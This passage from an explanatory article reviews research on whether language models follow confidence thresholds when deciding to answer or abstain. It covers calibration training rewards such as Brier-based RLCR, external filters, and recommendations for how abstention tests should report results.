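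So most of them didn't apply the threshold even when they had the number to compare it with. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 are harder to judge, because their own assessment of the answer affected their decisions about as much as the stated probability did. The average also rose to 0.18 when Moon posed the choice abstractly, without a question or an answer. Qwen3-14B did much better than the 12 models, at 0.46, but the threshold had little effect on its decisions about its own answers, as the table above shows.

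### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can apply the threshold t if the model doesn't. Moon had each model give its best answer, then took the probability it assigned to that answer being true. He corrected this probability using questions with known answers, and the program released the answer only if the corrected probability was above t. This guarantees that raising t never increases coverage.

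The program released 46% of answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, while the models with the extra line answered 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold. At t = 0.5, where an abstention earns half a point, the program scored 0.067 points more per question than the models. At the higher thresholds their scores were nearly equal because both declined most questions.

These results used a correction fitted on questions from the same collection as the test questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program released too many wrong answers. At t = 0.75 it answered 29% of questions and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. Fitting the correction on PopQA and applying it to TriviaQA made the program too cautious, but it still did better than the models' own decisions at t = 0.5. A food-ordering company that fitted the correction to regular customers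 could release too many wrong answers to new ones.

### Do larger models respond to the rule?

Moon's main models are small, and results for larger ones are mixed. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that confidence influences whether a model abstains. They had GPT-4o answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options, then repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its later abstentions far better than question difficulty did.

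To test whether low confidence caused abstention, they recorded Gemma 3 27B's internal activity on questions where its confidence was high and on questions where it was low. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activity on new questions, or subtracted it. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed it most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence.

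Even so, GPT-4o placed its abstentions poorly. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. With the fifth option, it declined 56.6% of them, but only 69.1% of its remaining answers were right. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its abstentions did, with an AUROC of 0.90. A rough calculation, which assumes bell-shaped distributions of confidence, suggests that it would have scored above 90% by answering the same number of questions but choosing those it was most confident about. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it warned that some questions might have no right option, although they all had one.

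Kumaran and colleagues also gave the models thresholds from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon points out that it already declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. It should have declined none, because the best of four options has at least a 25% chance of being right if one of them is. The original prompt had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most at the 100% threshold. Its results therefore show what it can do with favourable wording.

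Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models barely responded to penalties for wrong answers. Their test, RiskEval, states a penalty between 0.1 and 100 for each wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, kept answering nearly everything. Also telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

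The models' stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either. This seems correct, because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, though Wang and colleagues count it as a failure to take the penalty into account. The models went wrong in deciding when to answer. At a penalty of 10, a model should be at least 91% sure before answering. GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 51%, yet at penalties of 10 or more, only 19% of its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence.

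When the researchers themselves applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence, all ten models scored higher. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.69 to −0.004. But none of the ten scored above zero, so always abstaining would still have been better.

### Rewards, penalties and principles

The rules in these tests combine a penalty, a reward and a way to abstain. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied these parts separately. They also tested whether models abstained on the questions they would have got wrong, by making them give a best guess at each question they had declined. Their score is the share of wrong answers a model withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. A model that withholds every wrong answer and no right ones scores 1, and one that declines at random scores about zero.

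The I-CALM prompt asks the model to state its confidence, gives the payoffs (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining) and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The table compares I-CALM on PopQA with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and with a filter that releases only the answers with the highest stated confidence, set to answer the same share of questions as I-CALM.

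| Model | "I don't know": coverage | "I don't know": selection | I-CALM: coverage | I-CALM: selection | Filter: selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 0.35 | 56% | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 0.31 | 71% | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.01 | 45% | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Given the plain instruction, Llama 3 8B declined almost everything, so its error rate was low but it didn't usefully select which questions to answer. I-CALM did much better with that model, but with GPT-5 mini it did slightly worse than the filter, so a carefully worded prompt doesn't always beat a simple rule applied outside the model.

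GPT-5 mini followed the arithmetic only loosely when payoffs were extreme. With the standard payoffs, answering is worthwhile above 70% confidence. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 moves that threshold to 99.4%, but the share of wrong answers the model withheld hardly changed (from 48.1% to 47.4%). Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased that share to 77.6%. At that reward, abstaining earns 40 times as much as a right answer, so the model should have answered nothing, yet it still gave 67.7% of its right answers.

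### When none of the options is right

A model may also have to notice that a question offers no acceptable answer. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from ten-option mathematics questions. The model could pick a remaining option and lose a point, or abstain and score zero. Kim and Jung instructed it to abstain if no listed option was valid.

Kim and Jung looked separately at the questions each model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test, which largely rules out ignorance as an explanation for errors. Gemini 3.0 Flash still picked a wrong option in 9.1% of these cases, GPT-5 in 10.2%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano in 45.5%.

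Wording again mattered more than the penalty. Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate was 31.2% when the instructions gave only the payoffs. With the explicit instruction, it stayed between 9.1% and 10.2% as the penalty varied from 0.5 to 2. This is weaker evidence than RiskEval's that models don't adjust to the stakes. Because a right answer was worth four points, these penalties moved the confidence threshold for answering only from 11% to 33%, and a model that has worked out an answer missing from the list should consider every listed option less than 11% likely.

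A fair test would also include the complete questions, with abstention available, so that always abstaining no longer gets a perfect result.

### Adding a Brier score to the training reward

Models might respond better to a scoring rule if training had rewarded them for following it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many replies, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward for questions with known answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so it encourages guessing just as binary grading does.

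Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second subtracts the Brier loss.

This reward is twice the earlier average over evenly spread thresholds. An honest report therefore has an expected reward of p², where p is the answer's chance of being right. The model maximizes its expected reward by giving its most likely answer and stating its real confidence in it, so accuracy and calibration are compatible.

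The logarithmic loss doesn't have this property. If it replaced the Brier loss, an honest report would have an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.1 this is −0.23, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero. A model would earn more by giving the deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

The difference comes from how much more an answer scores when it is right than when it is wrong, at a given confidence q. For an honest forecaster, the expected score rises at exactly this rate with p, the probability of being right. The Brier term contributes 2q − 1, which is never below −1, so one point for a right answer is enough to offset it. A large enough reward can likewise offset any bounded proper score. The logarithmic term contributes ln q − ln(1 − q), which has no lower limit as q approaches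 zero, so no fixed reward for accuracy can always outweigh it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require two paragraphs of evidence. They kept both paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third and removed both for the rest, adding irrelevant paragraphs throughout. The table also gives averages over six question sets from outside the training data.

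| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one point. Asking the model trained only for accuracy to reason about its uncertainty reduced calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

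The gain in discrimination was smaller. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy that always reported 62% confidence would have scored 0.235. Averages over the three conditions can't show how much the model's confidence fell when a useful paragraph was missing. On the other datasets, the model's calibration error was still 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

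### Training a decision or a confidence

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-4B and mathematics problems to compare training a model to obey a threshold with training it to report its confidence.

In the first approach, each prompt stated a random threshold t between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t) points. This failed in preliminary experiments because the model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold, and it declined too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer loses no points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalty probably contributes too. It is 99 points at t = 0.99, and its average over all thresholds is infinite, so a few extreme cases can dominate training.

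In the second approach, the model stated a confidence and the researchers applied the threshold afterwards. They averaged the reward over all thresholds, which gave the same formula as RLCR. On a set of 100 very hard problems, the trained model's AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.71 for GPT-5. The trained model solved 39.5% of the problems, slightly more than the ordinary version. GPT-5 solved far more (68%), but its confidence was less useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

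Wu and colleagues then tested the model on SimpleQA without further training and concluded that calibration is a transferable skill. Their evidence only partly supports this. The model became better at recognising its errors, with its AUROC rising from 0.56 before training to 0.70. But it got only 5.8% of the questions right, and its calibration error of 0.46 implies an average confidence of around 50%. Its Brier score was 0.34, far worse than the 0.05 it would have got by reporting 6% confidence every time.

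Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B directly on the decision, using examples of when to answer and when to decline at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient t = 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, with 64% at t = 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon asked this version to keep its reply to a few words, the share it answered at t = 0.75 rose from 5% to 93%.

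### A trained policy against a filter

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches in a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a policy in which the model itself answers or declines. They also left the original model unchanged and tested two ways of deciding which of its answers to release:

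- a calibrated filter, which corrects the probability the model gives that its answer is true
- a learned selector, a copy of the model trained on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs to predict whether an answer is right.

The researchers did all the training and calibration on TriviaQA, then tested each method on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. For the tests, they set the threshold t to 0.65 and 0.85, values the policies hadn't seen in training. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and an abstention earned zero. The table averages the scores and coverage over both thresholds.

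| Method | TriviaQA: score | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: errors among answers | NQ-Open: score | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best of the four trained policies | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Calibrated filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
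| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Training greatly reduced wrong answers, but mostly by making the model decline more often. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the best policy's coverage on TriviaQA fell by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for a control policy that saw the same prompts but always trained with a penalty based on t = 0.75. Varying the penalty during training therefore did not visibly improve the model's response to the threshold.

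The training method may be one reason, because it compares several replies to the same question. If every reply gives an answer, changing the threshold t shifts all their rewards equally and doesn't affect the comparison. The model therefore learns about the threshold only from groups in which at least one reply abstains.

The selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the filter and made fewer errors. At t = 0.85, the filter released just two answers out of 2,000, while the selector released about 21% with an error rate of 11.3%. But on NQ-Open, no method beat always abstaining. At t = 0.85, 34% of the selector's released answers were wrong, more than twice the 15% the threshold allows.

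Some of those errors came from the marking, which required an exact match with a listed answer. A review of 150 replies found 40 correct ones that the program had marked wrong. After these were corrected, the selector still led on TriviaQA, and its score on NQ-Open rose but stayed negative. The comparison is also weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because each policy trained on only 504 questions and results varied widely between runs.

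### What trained confidence measures

Confidence trained on one set of questions repeatedly does worse on another, as SuffiCE's did. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer an explanation in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with that probability (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics outside the training data.

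The researchers then compared the trained confidence with the consistency of the model's answers, which measures how concentrated the model's probability is on one option, right or wrong. A model that puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of three others has an accuracy of 1% but a consistency of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

On arithmetic questions similar to its training data, one model's confidence correlated more strongly with its accuracy (0.99) than with the consistency of its answers (0.84). On medical topics it hadn't trained on, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Across datasets, confidence followed accuracy less closely and consistency more closely as questions became less similar to the training data. The models seem to have learned how accurate they are on familiar kinds of questions, and to have relied on the consistency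 of their answers elsewhere.

This limit is serious when a model repeats the same error. On the medical questions, the trained confidence was often high when the model kept choosing the same wrong option. Neither a stated penalty nor an external threshold would make it abstain in those cases. In the food-ordering app, an assistant might say "yes" every time it sees the flatmate's two vegetarian orders, and if its confidence was trained on trivia, it would probably be high because the answer is consistent. Training on the outcomes of similar records could teach the assistant that such orders are often misleading.

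In a small study, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) sampled three more answers from two models to each of 100 trivia questions. One model repeated its original answer all three times in four of its nine errors, and the other did so in two of its eight. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement between the sampled answers did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 compared with 0.77 and 0.79. Stated confidence can therefore contain information that agreement does not capture, at least on easy questions where a model makes few errors. Yax and colleagues tested only small models that answered without reasoning, and larger ones may recognise more of their repeated errors.

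### What a test has to report

An abstention rate alone can't show whether a model follows the rule or reacts to its wording. The table below uses the earlier invented test, in which "yes" is 60% likely to be right for the half of users with two vegetarian orders and 99% likely for the half with a message saying they are vegetarian. All four assistants in the table abstain on half of the users at t = 0.75.

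| Assistant | Abstention at t = 0.5 | Abstention at t = 0.75 | Abstentions at t = 0.75 that fall on thin evidence | Score at t = 0.5 (L = 1) | Score at t = 0.75 (L = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Always declines when evidence is thin | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Declines at random, but only at t = 0.75 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.09 |
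| Declines at random at both thresholds | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

A test therefore has to report how often the model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it declines. Moon recommends reporting all three because a model can do well on one and badly on another. The second assistant looks perfect at t = 0.75, and only the other threshold shows that it ignores the rule. The third responds to the threshold but declines the wrong questions.

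To measure how a model responds to the threshold, a tester should ask the same questions at several thresholds, keep the rest of the prompt fixed, and record both reversals and average abstention. To see which questions the model declines, the tester can require a best guess for each one, as Zong and colleagues did, and compare the model with a filter that rejects the same number of the model's least confident answers.

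In Moon's study, the result of that last comparison depended on how abstentions were coded and how answers that differed between prompts were handled, so a tester should repeat it with a second grader. The whole test is also worth repeating with a harmless change to the prompt, such as a request for short replies, because a model that has learned when to abstain should still decline the same questions.
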